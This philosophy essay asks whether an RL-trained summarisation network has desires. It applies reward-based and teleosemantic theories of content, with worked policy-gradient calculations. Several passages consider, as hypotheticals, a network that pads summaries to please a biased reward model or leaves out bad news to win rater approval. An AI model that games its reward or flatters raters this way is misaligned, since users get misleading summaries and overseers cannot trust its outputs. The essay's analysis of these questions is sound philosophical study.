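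A review of Schroeder's *Three Faces of Desire* (2004) in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews raises a more serious objection. Schroeder argues, roughly, that being rewarded is getting something one desires, so the science of reinforcement will reveal what desire is. The reviewer points out that this works only if "reward" has the same meaning throughout. In psychology, a reward is whatever reinforces behaviour, even if the animal is unaware of it, while in ordinary speech it is something a person deserves or has worked for. Machine learning adds a third meaning, in which a reward is a number. Engineers can reward a network in this sense without giving it anything it wants.

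Pober accepts the general approach but thinks Arpaly and Schroeder chose the wrong part of the system. He identifies a desire with the prediction that something will be rewarding. Marge, for example, has never eaten frogs' legs and finds the idea disgusting, but she tries them out of politeness and loves them. Her reward system was presumably ready to respond to that taste, so the original theory seems to imply that she already wanted frogs' legs while the thought disgusted her. On Pober's version, she began to want them when she came to expect them to be good, which is more plausible.

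### The missing reward system

Haas, in *Reinforcement learning*, points out that in machine learning the reward comes from outside the system, and researchers design it to communicate what they want the system to achieve. Animals have no such source, so the taste of an apple or the warmth of an embrace is just a sensation until something in the animal treats it as a reward. Dretske and Schroeder could therefore assume that the reward mechanism was inside the creature whose desires they were describing.

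The summariser's learning mechanism was outside the network. During reinforcement learning, the reward model scored each summary, and other software worked out how to change the weights. The company then deployed the summariser with fixed weights and without the reward model or the other software. Strictly speaking, nothing in the summariser has ever used a representation of rater approval to drive changes in its weights.

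The simplest conclusion is that the summariser has no desires. It could still have beliefs, because training recruited its indicators, but it would write summaries much as Quinn's man turns on radios. But a model with fixed weights can change its behaviour during a conversation, for instance after a user complains. If it did this by comparing its results with something it treated as success, it would have its own small reward system in its activations, and so might have desires.

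This conclusion is less secure than it looks because the support for the reward theory comes from mammals, in which a single system seems to drive learning and also to be needed for action. Tan cites severe Parkinson's disease, which destroys the relevant cells and leaves patients unable to move voluntarily. That is a good reason to identify desire with this system in mammals. But in the summariser's case, the training software drove the learning, while the weights produce the behaviour. The evidence from mammals doesn't show which of these roles matters for desire when different systems fill them. Suppose a drug stops Nora from learning by reward but changes nothing else about her. She goes to the kitchen for tea, finds the tin empty and looks in another cupboard. It would be odd to deny that she wants tea. Schroeder could say that the drug has only blocked her reward system and left its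 organisation intact, but this is harder to defend if she never recovers.

So perhaps the summariser keeps whatever desires past reward gave it. Butlin defends a similar view about agency, on which a system is an agent if it performs actions, and an output is an action if the right kind of learning explains why the system produces it. Systems then become agents gradually as they train, and they remain agents after engineers freeze their weights. Butlin prefers this to the view that a system is an agent only while it can still learn. Extending the account to desires requires something like Papineau's schema, on which desires depend only on past selection, whether or not the system can still learn.

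The schema requires a state inside the network that once helped to bring about approval and that training favoured for doing so, and this state is difficult to find. If the network contains nothing but many connections from situations to outputs, training has given it habits, and a history of reward doesn't by itself turn a habit into a desire.

One could also attribute the desire to the network and its trainers together, though such a desire could not explain what a finished network does. During training, this combined system had everything the reward theory requires. The reward model represented what raters liked, the update software used its scores to drive learning, and the summariser produced the behaviour. But if a breeder keeps only puppies with floppy ears, the breeder wants floppy ears, and it adds nothing to say that the breeder and the dogs jointly want them. The idea is more useful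 where the combined system favours something that none of the people want. The reward model in Stiennon and colleagues' project, for example, was biased towards long summaries, although nobody had asked for padding. Even then, the desire would end when the company disconnected the summariser from the rest of the system, unless the company kept updating the summariser from users' ratings.

The view that networks keep their desires is therefore the most promising of these for a network already in use, but its support comes from Papineau. Dretske's and Schroeder's theories of desire give no reason to think that the summariser wants rater approval.

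### A critic inside the system

Some reinforcement learning systems contain part of the missing machinery. An actor–critic system has an actor, which chooses what to do, and a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow from the present situation. After each step, the system calculates an error:

error = R + γV(next) − V(now)

R is the reward just received, V is the critic's estimate for a situation, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A positive error raises the critic's estimate of the earlier situation and makes the actor more likely to repeat what it did.

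Haas uses coffee to show how an estimate of future reward differs from reward. Drinking coffee is rewarding. Grinding the beans isn't, but it is valuable because it leads to coffee. Suppose the critic assigns a value of 2 to having whole beans and 5 to having ground coffee, and that γ is 0.9. Grinding the beans brings no reward, so the error is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5, which still makes the actor more likely to grind beans. A representation of ground coffee has driven reward-based learning, which is what the reward theory says a desire does. Tan concludes that actor–critic systems can plausibly have desires.

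This may show only that they can want things as means. According to the review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Schroeder counts a representation as an intrinsic desire only if it could go on producing reward signals without its association with other things. The critic's estimates fail this test, because if coffee stopped bringing reward, the errors would turn negative and its estimated value for ground coffee would fall. The original source of reward, R, is still outside the network. Pober's version is more favourable to the critic, because it takes desires to be predictions of reward, and the critic makes such predictions.

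Engineers could put the source of R inside as well. A robot might calculate its reward from its own battery gauge and keep learning for as long as it runs. Such a robot would be much closer to an animal, though its desires might be surprising. Schroeder holds that when a hungry child reaches for a bread roll, the only thing the child wants for its own sake is to keep quantities such as blood sugar at their proper level. The reviewer finds this a stretch. By the same reasoning, the robot would want a charged battery for its own sake and would want to reach its charging dock only as a means to that. But with language models, the critic is normally just a training aid. Once the company removes it, the actor is in the same position as the summariser.

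### Long sequences of behaviour

Hilbert, in *Content, intention, and explanation*, argues that even if Dretske can explain individual pieces of behaviour, he has trouble explaining long sequences. Some sequences work by chaining, where the environment happens to prompt each step at the right time, as when a squirrel cracks a nut, sees the kernel and eats it. In other sequences, some steps make sense only on the assumption that the goal will be reached. Suppose Nora has booked a flight to Lisbon on Friday and cancels her dinner for that evening. Cancelling dinner doesn't help her reach Lisbon, and nothing in her surroundings prompts it.

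Reinforcement learning can explain chaining even when the reward comes late. Butlin describes a method called Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each situation and corrects its estimates with an error much like the critic's. Suppose one action leads to a second situation, where another action leads to a large reward. When the system first gets the reward, only its estimate for the last action rises. The next time it reaches the second situation, that higher estimate raises its estimate for the action that led there. Earlier actions gain value in this way, so the system can come to choose an action that brings no immediate reward over one that does.

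Nora's cancelled dinner requires more than this, because she may never have faced such a clash before. R-Max, another method Butlin describes, is a better comparison. It keeps one table of the situation it expects after each action and another of the reward it expects in each situation. Before acting, it looks a fixed number of steps ahead and chooses the action that begins the most rewarding sequence, which may be one it has never tried. According to *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, systems that search ahead with a model of their environment may even act for reasons. This is a reasonable reply to Hilbert, but it relies on much more than the conditioning that Dretske took as his model.

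R-Max also shows what a network would need to keep its desires after training. Its reward table is part of the system, and it consults that table whenever it chooses an action. If engineers froze both tables, R-Max would stop learning, but it would still plan how to reach outcomes with high rewards in the reward table and change its plan when its situation changed. That is much more like wanting something than having a fixed set of habits is. Nobody writes such a table into a language model, so anyone who thinks the summariser still wants approval has to find something in its weights that serves the same function.

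## Whether gradient descent selects in the required sense

On Papineau's schema, the summariser can want rater approval only if its training was a selection process, one that favoured some state in it because of what earlier states of that type caused. The usual examples are natural selection and a bird's learning. Gradient descent differs from both, and looking at what a single update does helps to judge whether the differences matter.

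### Two update rules

In supervised learning, the training data supply an answer and the update makes the network more likely to give it. The rule is:

new θ = θ + η ∇ log p(y* | x)

Here θ stands for all the network's weights, x for the input (say, a report) and y* for the answer in the data (a summary somebody wrote). The network currently gives that answer probability p(y* | x). The gradient, ∇, is the slope of the logarithm of this probability with respect to each weight. The learning rate, η, is a small number that sets the size of the step. The loss is −log p(y* | x), so raising the logarithm is the same as reducing the loss.

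In reinforcement learning, where the network samples its own output, y, the simplest policy-gradient rule is:

new θ = θ + η A ∇ log π(y | x)

π(y | x) is the probability that the policy, which is the same network, gave to the output it sampled. A is the advantage, meaning how much higher the score was than expected, for example than the average score for summaries of the same report. If the score was disappointing, A is negative and the update makes the output less likely.

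Suppose only two summaries are possible and the network gives each a probability of 0.5. A network computes a raw number for each output, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities:

p₁ = e^z₁ / (e^z₁ + e^z₂)

Both logits, z₁ and z₂, start at 0, so each summary has a probability of 0.5. For simplicity, the update here changes the logits directly, though in a real network it changes the weights behind them. The slope of log p₁ is 1 − p₁ = 0.5 with respect to the first logit and −p₂ = −0.5 with respect to the second. The network samples the first summary, which has an advantage of +1. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first logit rises by 0.1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.05 and the second falls by 0.05. The probability of the first summary is now 1 / (1 + e^−0.1), or about 0.525, and that of the second is about 0.475.

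A supervised update with the first summary as the supplied answer gives exactly the same numbers. The two updates differ in where the summary came from. Supervised learning can teach a network an answer it would never have produced, while a policy-gradient update can reward only what the network has sampled.

### What an update credits

The log probability of a real summary is the sum of the log probabilities of its many tokens, and the simplest method multiplies them all by the same advantage. Suppose a summary of the bridge report mentions the corroded cable, ends with a sentence beginning "Overall", and gets a high score. The update makes both the mention and the ending more likely, even if the raters cared only about the cable. It credits every weight that made the summary more likely, whether or not that weight helped to earn the score. Engineers call the task of working out which parts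 of a system's behaviour were responsible for a result the credit assignment problem.

Repetition solves part of the problem. Suppose the policy independently chooses whether to mention the cable and whether to end with "Overall", each with a probability of 0.5. A summary scores 1 if it mentions the cable and 0 if it doesn't, so the average score is 0.5 and the advantage is +0.5 or −0.5. Each choice has its own logit, and the push on that logit is the advantage times the slope.

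| Summary | Advantage | Push towards mentioning the cable | Push towards ending with "Overall" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cable and "Overall" | +0.5 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Cable only | +0.5 | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| "Overall" only | −0.5 | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| Neither | −0.5 | +0.25 | +0.25 |

All four summaries push the network towards mentioning the cable. Their pushes on the ending cancel out if the four kinds of summary turn up equally often, but the first summary alone would have pushed the network towards the ending as much as towards mentioning the cable.

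Something similar happens in evolution. A gene with no useful effect can spread because it lies close to a useful gene on the same chromosome and offspring tend to inherit the two together. Biologists call this hitchhiking. Over many generations, sexual reproduction shuffles the chromosomes and separates the two genes, much as sampling many summaries separates the cable from the ending.

Shuffling doesn't help if a single gene or a single weight has two effects. Suppose one weight raises both logits. Its average push is 0.25 from the cable and 0 from the ending, so it increases, and "Overall" becomes more common even though it doesn't raise the score. The scores don't depend on the ending, so they never push it back down. (A penalty for straying from the fine-tuned version, such as Stiennon and colleagues used, would hold it back somewhat.) A historical theory handles this case well. The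 weight increased because it got the cable mentioned, so its function is to get the cable mentioned, and the ending is a side effect, like the thump of the heart.

A more general result lies behind the example. If R(y) is the score of output y, then the average policy-gradient step, over everything the policy might sample, is proportional to:

Σ π(y | x) R(y) ∇ log π(y | x) = ∇ Σ π(y | x) R(y)

The two sides are equal because π ∇ log π is the same as ∇π. Subtracting the average score from R(y) to get the advantage changes nothing here, since the probabilities always sum to 1. The right-hand side is the slope of the expected score, so on average an update changes each weight in proportion to how much changing it would raise the score. Any one update may reward an accident, and some accidents survive in a short training run. But over many updates, weights change because of their effect on the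 score, which is the kind of explanation a historical theory needs.

### Differences from natural selection

Natural selection works on a population of organisms that differ from one another. Some leave more offspring because of how they differ, and their offspring inherit the difference. An ordinary training run has one network and no offspring, and each update overwrites the previous weights. The training software calculates which small change to the weights would help and then makes it, rather than making several variants of the network and keeping the best, as a breeder might.

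This last difference is potentially the most serious, because a selected-effects theory explains a trait by what earlier instances of it did. Suppose a connection has a weight of 0 and carries a signal of strength 2 from a unit that responds to the word "corroded". It contributes 0 × 2 = 0 to the logit for mentioning the cable, so it has never affected anything. But the slope is 2, since increasing the weight by 0.01 would raise the logit by 0.02. If the summary in the data mentions the cable, the update strengthens the connection because of what it *would* do, whereas evolution can't favour wings before some animal has them.

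After that first update, however, the connection has effects that help to explain why it stays. The push towards the right answer is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives that answer, so the push is fifty times smaller at p = 0.99 than at p = 0.5. Once the connection and its neighbours make the right answer almost certain, this effect nearly stops them from changing. That comes close to Wright's condition that X is there because it does Z.

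Reinforcement learning is closer to natural selection because it involves trying out different outputs, though not different weights. An outcome therefore has to occur before training can favour it, as the first condition of Papineau's schema requires.

Training explains more than natural selection does in one respect. The philosopher Justin Garson doubts that natural selection can explain why a particular zebra, Amadi, has stripes. Selection explains why stripes are common among zebras, but Amadi's own stripes depend on inheritance and development. Gradient descent acts on a single network, so the history of updates explains why that particular network has its weights.

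### Learning as stabilisation

Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), argue that language models undergo a form of artificial selection during training. On their view, the function of a configuration of weights depends on how it helped reduce the loss. The crucial difference they see from natural selection is that mutations are random, while gradient descent moves weights towards lower loss. They don't think this matters to a historical theory of content, since in both cases optimisation gives a clear sense of a goal and of normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it.

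They seem to be right about randomness. If biologists discovered that useful mutations were more common than chance would predict, hearts would still be for pumping blood. But optimisation by itself doesn't create a function. A ball rolling into a valley also lowers its potential energy, and reaching the bottom isn't the ball's function.

Butlin compares natural selection and learning more fully, identifying five elements they share: an entity with features that can persist or change, an environment, inputs from the environment, outputs that affect the environment, and feedback that determines which features persist. In natural selection, the entity is a population and the feedback is how many offspring its members have. In the summariser's training, the entity is the network, its features are combinations of weights, and the feedback is the scores. So the entity need not be a population.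 The ball doesn't fit the scheme, because it produces no outputs that lead to feedback.

Butlin builds on the work of the philosopher Nicholas Shea. In *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), Shea names particular processes instead of trying to repair Wright's general definition of function. These processes, which include natural selection and learning from feedback, can "stabilise" a feature because of its effects, and Shea says the feature then has the function of producing those effects. The split hose is not the product of any of these processes, so it has no function on his account. Shea gives a reason for including learning, which helps answer the worry that his list excludes the hose arbitrarily. Like natural selection, learning develops complex systems that can produce outcomes robustly, especially by using representations.

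Butlin extends this reasoning to machines, which is necessary because the split hose nearly fits the five elements. The scientist's collapse is a kind of feedback that preserves the split, but a single accident like this doesn't build anything. Training makes many small changes, each building on the last, and can produce a system that summarises reports that were not in its training data. On Shea's approach, the case for counting gradient descent as selection is therefore strong, even for supervised learning, where the network's outputs don't affect the next input.

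### Competition inside a network

Garson also thinks functions can arise without copying. In *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function* (2022), a trait's function is the activity that contributed to its bearer's differential reproduction, or differential retention, within a population. Something can therefore acquire a function by outlasting its rivals. Neurons don't reproduce, but some last longer than others because of their size, shape or connections. An infant may learn that a piercing cry attracts its father more reliably than a softer one, and so keep using the piercing cry. Garson counts both as selection.

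In any case, copying isn't enough to create a function. Garson recounts Kenneth Schaffner's example of a machine in which smooth ball bearings are more likely than rough ones to fall into certain gaps, where the machine duplicates them. Smooth bearings soon outnumber rough ones, but their smoothness has no function.

Garson requires a population because, if survival alone were enough, too many things would have functions. On a beach, soft rocks wear away and hard ones remain, but hardness doesn't have the function of resisting the waves. He first replied that one rock's erosion has no effect on another's. Critics then thought of rocks that do affect one another, by rubbing together in the surf or colliding as they roll down a mountain. He now says that the members of a population must use a common resource and thereby affect one another's ability to use it, as animals do at a pool of water.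 This excludes the rocks because they don't use a common resource.

A single network may contain things that meet this requirement, such as its possible outputs. Each report gets one summary, and the probabilities of all possible summaries sum to 1, so when the first summary's probability rose to 0.525 in the example, the second's fell to 0.475. The tendencies to produce the two summaries compete for the same opportunities, much as the infant's two cries do.

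Circuits, which are sets of connected weights that carry out a computation together, are another candidate. Suppose two circuits could each make the right answer more likely. The push on each is proportional to the uncorrected error, which is 0.5 while the answer's probability is 0.5. If one circuit raises that probability to 0.9, the error falls to 0.1, and the push on the other circuit falls to a fifth of what it was. Engineers often also shrink all the weights slightly at each step, so a circuit that receives too little push will fade. The circuits therefore affect one another's survival by using up the error, which works as a limited resource, although comparing it to a pool of water is a stretch.

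There is some evidence that one circuit can displace another. Goldstein and Levinstein describe how Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained a network to do modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 plus 5 is 2. The network first memorised examples, then switched to a general method that amounts to placing the numbers on a circle and adding them there. The general method outlasted the memorised answers, presumably because of how it performed, though this doesn't prove that the two competed in Garson's sense.

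His theory also rightly assigns no function to some weights. If a word never occurs in training, the connections that respond only to that word may keep their starting values, persisting in the way a hard rock does.

Weights could have functions even if selection requires copying. Brandon Conley, one of the critics Garson answers, keeps the traditional theory and relies on derived functions, like that of the octopus's pattern. Evolution favoured a mechanism for pruning synapses, and the synapses that the mechanism leaves in place derive their functions from it. Similarly, engineers keep copying gradient-descent software because it finds weights that reduce the loss. The software therefore has that function directly, and the weights it produces derive the function of reducing whatever loss the engineers chose. On this view, gradient descent need not be a selection process. The designers' hopes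 still have no special role in determining the weights' functions, because the software does the same job whether they chose the loss well or badly.

### Which part of a network has the function

Even if training is a selection process, Papineau's schema applies to a state inside the network, and several things could be that state. A single weight is rarely a good candidate. A connection that helps get the cable mentioned may do so only because thousands of others send it the right signal, and the same value might do nothing in another network.

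Goldstein and Levinstein assign functions to configurations of weights, and contents to activations. This is sensible, because activations are temporary and training can't preserve them, but it can preserve weights that produce activations suited to each input. The activations then have derived functions.

Othello-GPT, which Goldstein and Levinstein use as a case study, is an example. Li and colleagues (2023) trained this network on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or describing the board. They also trained a probe, a simple second network, to classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or blank from Othello-GPT's activations. The probe was wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time. When the researchers edited the activations for a square, the predicted moves changed accordingly. Training scored only the predicted moves, so it presumably favoured weights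 that track the board because tracking the board improved those predictions. The activations for a particular position can have the function of representing it even if that position never came up in training.

But Goldstein and Levinstein report a later suggestion by Lin and colleagues (2024) that Othello-GPT chooses moves using thousands of narrow rules, alongside its model of the board. Training could have favoured each rule separately for its small contribution. If the summariser is like this, it may have a set of mere habits, such as one rule that adds reassuring phrases and another that adds length, but no state whose function is to get approval in general.

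Other findings look more like evidence of an aim. When the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku writes poetry, features for possible rhyming words become active before it writes the line that will end in one of them. An internal state seems to guide several words towards a particular ending. Training may have favoured the mechanism that forms such states. If so, each state has the derived function of bringing about its own rhyme. Whether such a state counts as a desire depends on what else it does, but it is at least the right kind of candidate.

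Butlin assigns functions to a system's features but goals only to the system as a whole, and sets stricter conditions for goals. The learning process must use information about how outputs affect later inputs and must promote some kind of feedback over whole episodes. A network called DQN, which learned to play Atari games by Q-learning, meets these conditions. Choosing repeatedly among slot machines with unknown payouts doesn't change what the system faces next, so Butlin denies that systems built for such problems are generally agents.

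The summariser could be described either way. If each whole summary is one output, its training resembles the slot machines, because it writes a summary, gets a score and moves on to an unrelated report. If each token is an output, its training resembles an Atari game, because every token becomes part of the next input and the score comes at the end. The second description is better, since the network produces its summaries one token at a time. Butlin also says that a language model could learn to choose words for the sake of later ones if its outputs affected its inputs during training and it had a way to evaluate whole sequences.

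On that description, the summariser's goal is a high score, though Butlin doesn't mean that the system has this goal in mind, as a person might. On the same account, a second network trained by supervised learning to copy the summariser's every output would not have the goal, because no reward entered into its updates. So the policy has the goal because of how engineers trained it, and the goal may not correspond to any particular internal state. Papineau's schema needs such a state, and the best candidates are still circuits together with the activations they produce.

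One might instead derive the functions of a network's parts from engineers' intentions. According to *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, Hurshman argues in *Do opaque algorithms have functions?* (2024) that the components of opaque networks have no such functions, because the engineers lack the necessary beliefs about how the components work. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* replies with the example of ancient Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because some of its minerals form plates that resist fracture. The Romans knew nothing about these plates, but they wanted concrete that would last, and the minerals arguably had the function of forming plates because the plates helped give the Romans what they wanted.

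The example is fairly convincing for parts that help a system do what people want from it. It is harder to apply to a circuit that pads summaries to suit the reward model, since padding doesn't contribute to anything the engineers wanted. But training still explains why that circuit exists. Hurshman's argument about intentions is not an objection to giving the circuit a function on historical grounds, because training updates can produce it without anyone having beliefs about it.

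### Tracing a state to its training data

If the content of a state depends on its history, people need to recover the history to know the content. The company may have kept every report, summary and score, but these records don't show which items shaped a given circuit. Training-data attribution is the attempt to estimate how much each training example contributed to what a model now does.

The most direct method is to leave out one example, train the network again and compare the results. For a million examples this would take a million further training runs. A cheaper method uses the gradients. A small change in the weights, Δθ, changes the log-probability of some output q by about ∇ log π(q | x′) · Δθ, where x′ is the input for q and the dot means multiplying the matching entries of the two lists and adding the results. If the change came from a policy-gradient update on an output y,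 then:

change in log π(q | x′) ≈ η A ∇ log π(q | x′) · ∇ log π(y | x)

Rewarding y therefore makes q more likely if weight changes that favour one tend to favour the other. In the example with two summaries, q and y are the same summary and the gradient is (0.5, −0.5). Squaring its entries and adding them gives 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, so the estimated change in log probability is 0.1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.05. The actual change, from log 0.5 to log 0.525, is about 0.049.

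If the company saved copies of the weights throughout training, engineers could add up estimates like this and list the hundred scored summaries that most raised the probability of the neat paragraph about drainage and paintwork. They could also replace log π(q | x′) with the strength of some internal activation to find out which examples strengthened a pattern they suspect is a desire.

Without the saved copies, the results would be less reliable as history. According to *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks* (2024), training is often extremely sensitive to the order of the data. The same example can have a large effect at one stage and almost none at another. Suppose an early summary did a lot to create a circuit, and the finished network already gives that summary a probability close to 1. Its gradient is now close to zero, so a calculation based only on the final weights would assign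 it almost no influence. The calculation might instead pick out examples that would still change the circuit if training continued, which may not be the ones that built it.

Complete records would remove that difficulty, but they would still show only which examples strengthened a circuit, not which of its effects it was selected for. Suppose the hundred summaries that most strengthened a circuit were all accurate, long and popular with raters. The attribution method would show that their scores strengthened the circuit, but that result would be equally compatible with the circuit being for accuracy, length or approval.

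## Which of the rewarded effects is the content

Even a full training history leaves open which of a circuit's effects the circuit is for. The claim that networks desire what their training rewarded depends on the answer. Its defenders can argue for it like this:

1. A desire is for whatever effect led selection or learning to favour states of its type.
2. Training favours states inside a network because those states raised the reward.
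3. The designers' intentions affect the network only through the reward.
4. So the network's desires are for the effect that training rewarded, and not for what the designers intended.

Premise 1, the most contested, is Papineau's rule from *The Teleological Theory of Representation* (1993). Dretske and Schroeder would reject it because, on their accounts, reward depends on desire and doesn't create it. Philosophers also reject it if they think that content depends on what a state does now.

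Premise 2 is fairly safe for reinforcement learning, though a critic could still doubt that the updates favour any single state that should count as a desire.

Premise 3 is too strong, because designers also choose the training data. But the argument needs only a weaker version, that the designers' intentions affect the network only through the data and the reward. Cappelen and Dever describe an imaginary network, SmartCredit, that assigns credit scores to a bank's customers. Its programmers trained it on millions of old cases until its outputs came close to the scores human assessors had given. With different data, the same program might have ended up guessing people's political affiliation. The programmers' wish for a credit-scoring program affected the network only through the changes that the data and the error scores made to its weights.

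The conclusion doesn't follow from these premises. Premise 3 is about the designers' desire, which is a state of their minds. But they wanted a summary from which a reader learns what matters, and producing such a summary is one of the network's effects. It may also be why raters approved. If so, it is among the effects that training rewarded, and the premises don't rule out that the network desires it. Similarly, a child whose parents praise her for sharing her toys may come to want the praise, but she may also come to want the other child to have a turn, even if her parents' hopes influenced her only through praise.

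### A chain of effects

When the summariser does well, its summary conveys what matters in the report. A rater then approves of the summary, it gets a high score, and the training software changes the weights to make similar summaries more likely. "The effect that training rewarded" could refer to more than one of these.

Suppose the engineers recorded, for each of 1,000 summaries, whether it achieved the intended outcome, whether the rater approved, and whether the score was high. To keep the example simple, the score always follows the rater's judgement.

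| Intended outcome | Rater approval | Score | Number of summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | High | 470 |
| No | No | Low | 470 |
| No | Yes | High | 30 |
| Yes | No | Low | 30 |

The intended outcome and approval agree in 940 cases, and in the other 60 the score follows approval. A summary that achieves the intended outcome gets a high score 470 times out of 500 (94 per cent), while an approved summary always does. A rough tally gives an effect +1 for each case where it and a high score are both present or both absent, and −1 for each case where only one is present. Approval's total is 1,000, and the intended outcome's is 940 − 60 = 880. Both effects were correlated with reward, but approval was somewhat more closely correlated.

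The same numbers fit two causal explanations, so they aren't enough to conclude that the network wants approval. Perhaps the raters read the reports carefully and approved of summaries that conveyed what mattered. In that case, the intended outcome helped raise the score by winning approval. Or perhaps the raters skimmed and approved of anything fluent, and the network's fluent summaries usually happened to be the informative ones. The intended outcome would then be a side effect that did nothing to raise the score. The engineers could find out by showing raters pairs of summaries that differ only in whether they mention the corroded cable. But even if the raters did care about the cable, both the intended outcome and approval would remain candidates for what the network wants.

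### The frog's signal

Philosophers have argued about the same problem for decades using the example of a frog. The frog shoots out its tongue at anything small, dark and moving, which in its natural surroundings is usually a fly. A signal in its brain connects the sight with the snap, and that signal might mean "fly", "food" or "small dark moving thing". Its meaning determines what counts as a mistake. When the frog snaps at a speck of dust, the signal is false if it means "fly" or "food", but true if it means "small dark moving thing".

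Jerry Fodor argued that natural selection can't settle whether the frog's target is flies or small dark moving things. If the small dark moving things in the frog's past were reliably flies, then snapping at either was equally useful. The usual reply, which is correct, is that selection favours a trait only for properties that made a causal difference, which is why hearts are for pumping blood and not for making noise. But this doesn't solve the problem, because several of the fly's properties made a causal difference. Its size, colour and movement made the frog snap, and its food value made the snap useful.

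Neander gives a clearer example. Suppose a trait in antelopes altered their haemoglobin, which increased their uptake of oxygen. This let them live on higher ground, where they found more food and so had more offspring. Selection favoured the trait for all of these effects. Papineau, in *Teleosemántica e Indeterminación* (the Spanish translation of a 1998 article), calls such a series a "concertina" of effects. If the raters approved of summaries because the summaries were informative, the summariser's training has the same structure.

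### The kimu

Sometimes selection favours a trait for an effect that the creature couldn't recognise. The philosopher Paul Pietroski imagined creatures called kimu, which were colour-blind until a mutation gave some of them a brain state, B, that occurs in response to red. These kimu enjoy the sight of red, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to see the sunrise or red flowers. Predators called snorf hunt in the valley at dawn, so the climbers avoid them, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone.

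Pietroski wants to say that the kimu like the sight of red and go looking for it. But climbing was useful because it got the kimu away from the snorf, so on Millikan's theory B means something like "fewer snorf this way", and the kimu climb because they want to avoid snorf. Living kimu may never have seen a snorf, and might not recognise one if they did. If somebody planted a red flag among a crowd of snorf, the kimu would eagerly go towards it.

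Millikan accepts this implication of her theory. She replies that food value is invisible too, yet a tortoise can think that there is food ahead. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carolyn Price defends her by arguing that avoiding predators is a better reason to climb a hill than watching the sun rise. But people do climb hills to watch the sun rise, and if a kimu wants to avoid snorf, it is hard to explain why it would walk up to the flag. Millikan may be right that a belief can be about something invisible, but Pietroski still seems right about what the kimu want.

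The summariser could be like the kimu. The score changed its weights during training but was never one of its inputs. A small network might learn to write smooth, cheerful paragraphs without representing raters. On Millikan's theory, it would seem to want approval. But if the company hired raters who hated cheerfulness, the network would go on writing cheerfully until further training changed it. So it is more natural to say that it wants cheerful paragraphs, if it wants anything. A large language model is less like the kimu because it has learned from a lot of writing about people and what they like, and may well represent its raters.

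### Rules for choosing an effect

Neander's solution relies on malfunction. In the antelope example, only the altered haemoglobin depends on the trait alone. If an antelope takes up too little oxygen, the cause may be a fault in its lungs. Neander allows that all the effects are functions of the trait, but says that the most immediate one is *specific* to it. To find this specific function, one divides the organism into systems, and the systems into parts, until the trait appears as an undivided part, and then looks at what the trait does at that level.

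Neander concludes that the frog's signal means "small dark moving thing". Papineau objects that detecting something isn't an effect. The signal has effects such as the tongue shooting out and catching something, and a theory of content should work out from these what the frog detects. Neander has since developed a theory on which a visual system can have the function of *responding* to something. The frog's visual system responds to size, colour and movement but not to food value, so selection can't have favoured it for responding to food value. This is a good answer about vision, but Neander restricts her theory to low-level, non-conceptual cognition, as Egan notes in *The Elusive Role of Normal-Proper Function in Cognitive Science*. Applying her ideas to a network's desires therefore goes beyond what she claimed.

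Suppose one circuit in the summariser makes it more likely to name a report's main finding. If the circuit does this, it hasn't malfunctioned, even if another circuit then buries the finding under padding or a rater rejects an informative summary, as raters did 30 times in the record. By Neander's test, the circuit's specific function is to get the summariser to name the main finding. That is close to what the designers wanted, though such a narrow function suggests a habit more than a desire. The result also depends on how one divides up the network, because circuits often lack the fairly clear boundaries that hearts and lungs have.

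Millikan's rule bases a state's content on what had to be true for the state to help preserve or spread the systems that use it, on the past occasions when it did so. Frogs got fed only when there was food where they snapped, so the signal means "food". (Gravity was also necessary, but Millikan excludes conditions that don't vary with the signal.) In the record, the rater had approved of all 500 summaries that got high scores, but 30 of them didn't achieve the intended outcome. So approval was necessary for a high score and the intended outcome wasn't, which suggests that the network wants approval.

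Papineau argues that Millikan has no good reason to stop at food when saying what the frog's signal means. Food doesn't help a frog that is allergic to it or made sterile by it, so the signal might just as well mean "something that will help me reproduce". The same objection applies to approval, which helped only because a high score followed. Since approval and a high score always occurred together in the record, Millikan's rule doesn't determine which one is the content.

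Papineau's own rule has two steps. Suppose Nora is hungry and lifts a spoonful of soup. The spoon enters her mouth, the soup reaches her stomach, she digests it, and in time it helps her stay healthy, survive and have children.

- Leave out the effects that depend on what she happens to believe. She lifts the spoon only because she believes there is soup in it. If she had believed that the only food was in a cupboard across the room, the same desire would have made her walk to the cupboard.
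- From the effects that remain, choose the one that is specific to the desire, in Neander's sense. If Nora's stomach can't digest the soup, her digestion has failed, but her desire has done its job.

So Nora wants food in her stomach. Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, says the same about thirst. A desire for water has done its specific job once it gets water into the body, even if the stomach is malfunctioning and the water doesn't help the person survive. The rule also seems to give the natural answer about the kimu. A kimu that reaches the red flag has got what it wants, and is simply unlucky that there are snorf around.

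Under this rule, what the summariser wants depends on how its behaviour changes with its beliefs. Suppose the prompt says that today's rater dislikes bad news. If the summariser leaves out the corroded cable, it had been reporting important findings only because it believed that raters liked them. The first step then eliminates the intended outcome, and the next effect is approval. If the summariser reports the cable anyway, and would do so whatever it believed about raters, the intended outcome is the earliest effect that remains. The 30 informative summaries that raters rejected are then like soup that Nora's stomach can't digest. If a network padded its summaries to suit the reward model even when it believed that raters would object, it would want a high score.

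These three networks might behave alike through all 1,000 summaries. So under Papineau's rule, past selection gives us the candidate contents, but to choose among them we also need to know how the network's beliefs and desires work together.

Papineau compares people with imaginary "super-brains", which care only about reproducing. A super-brain wants ice cream only as long as it believes that eating ice cream will help it reproduce, but a person who learns that ice cream is fattening may go on wanting it. A summariser that stayed accurate after learning that accuracy no longer earned a high score would be more like a person. One that stopped being accurate as soon as it learned this would be like a super-brain, with the score in place of reproduction.

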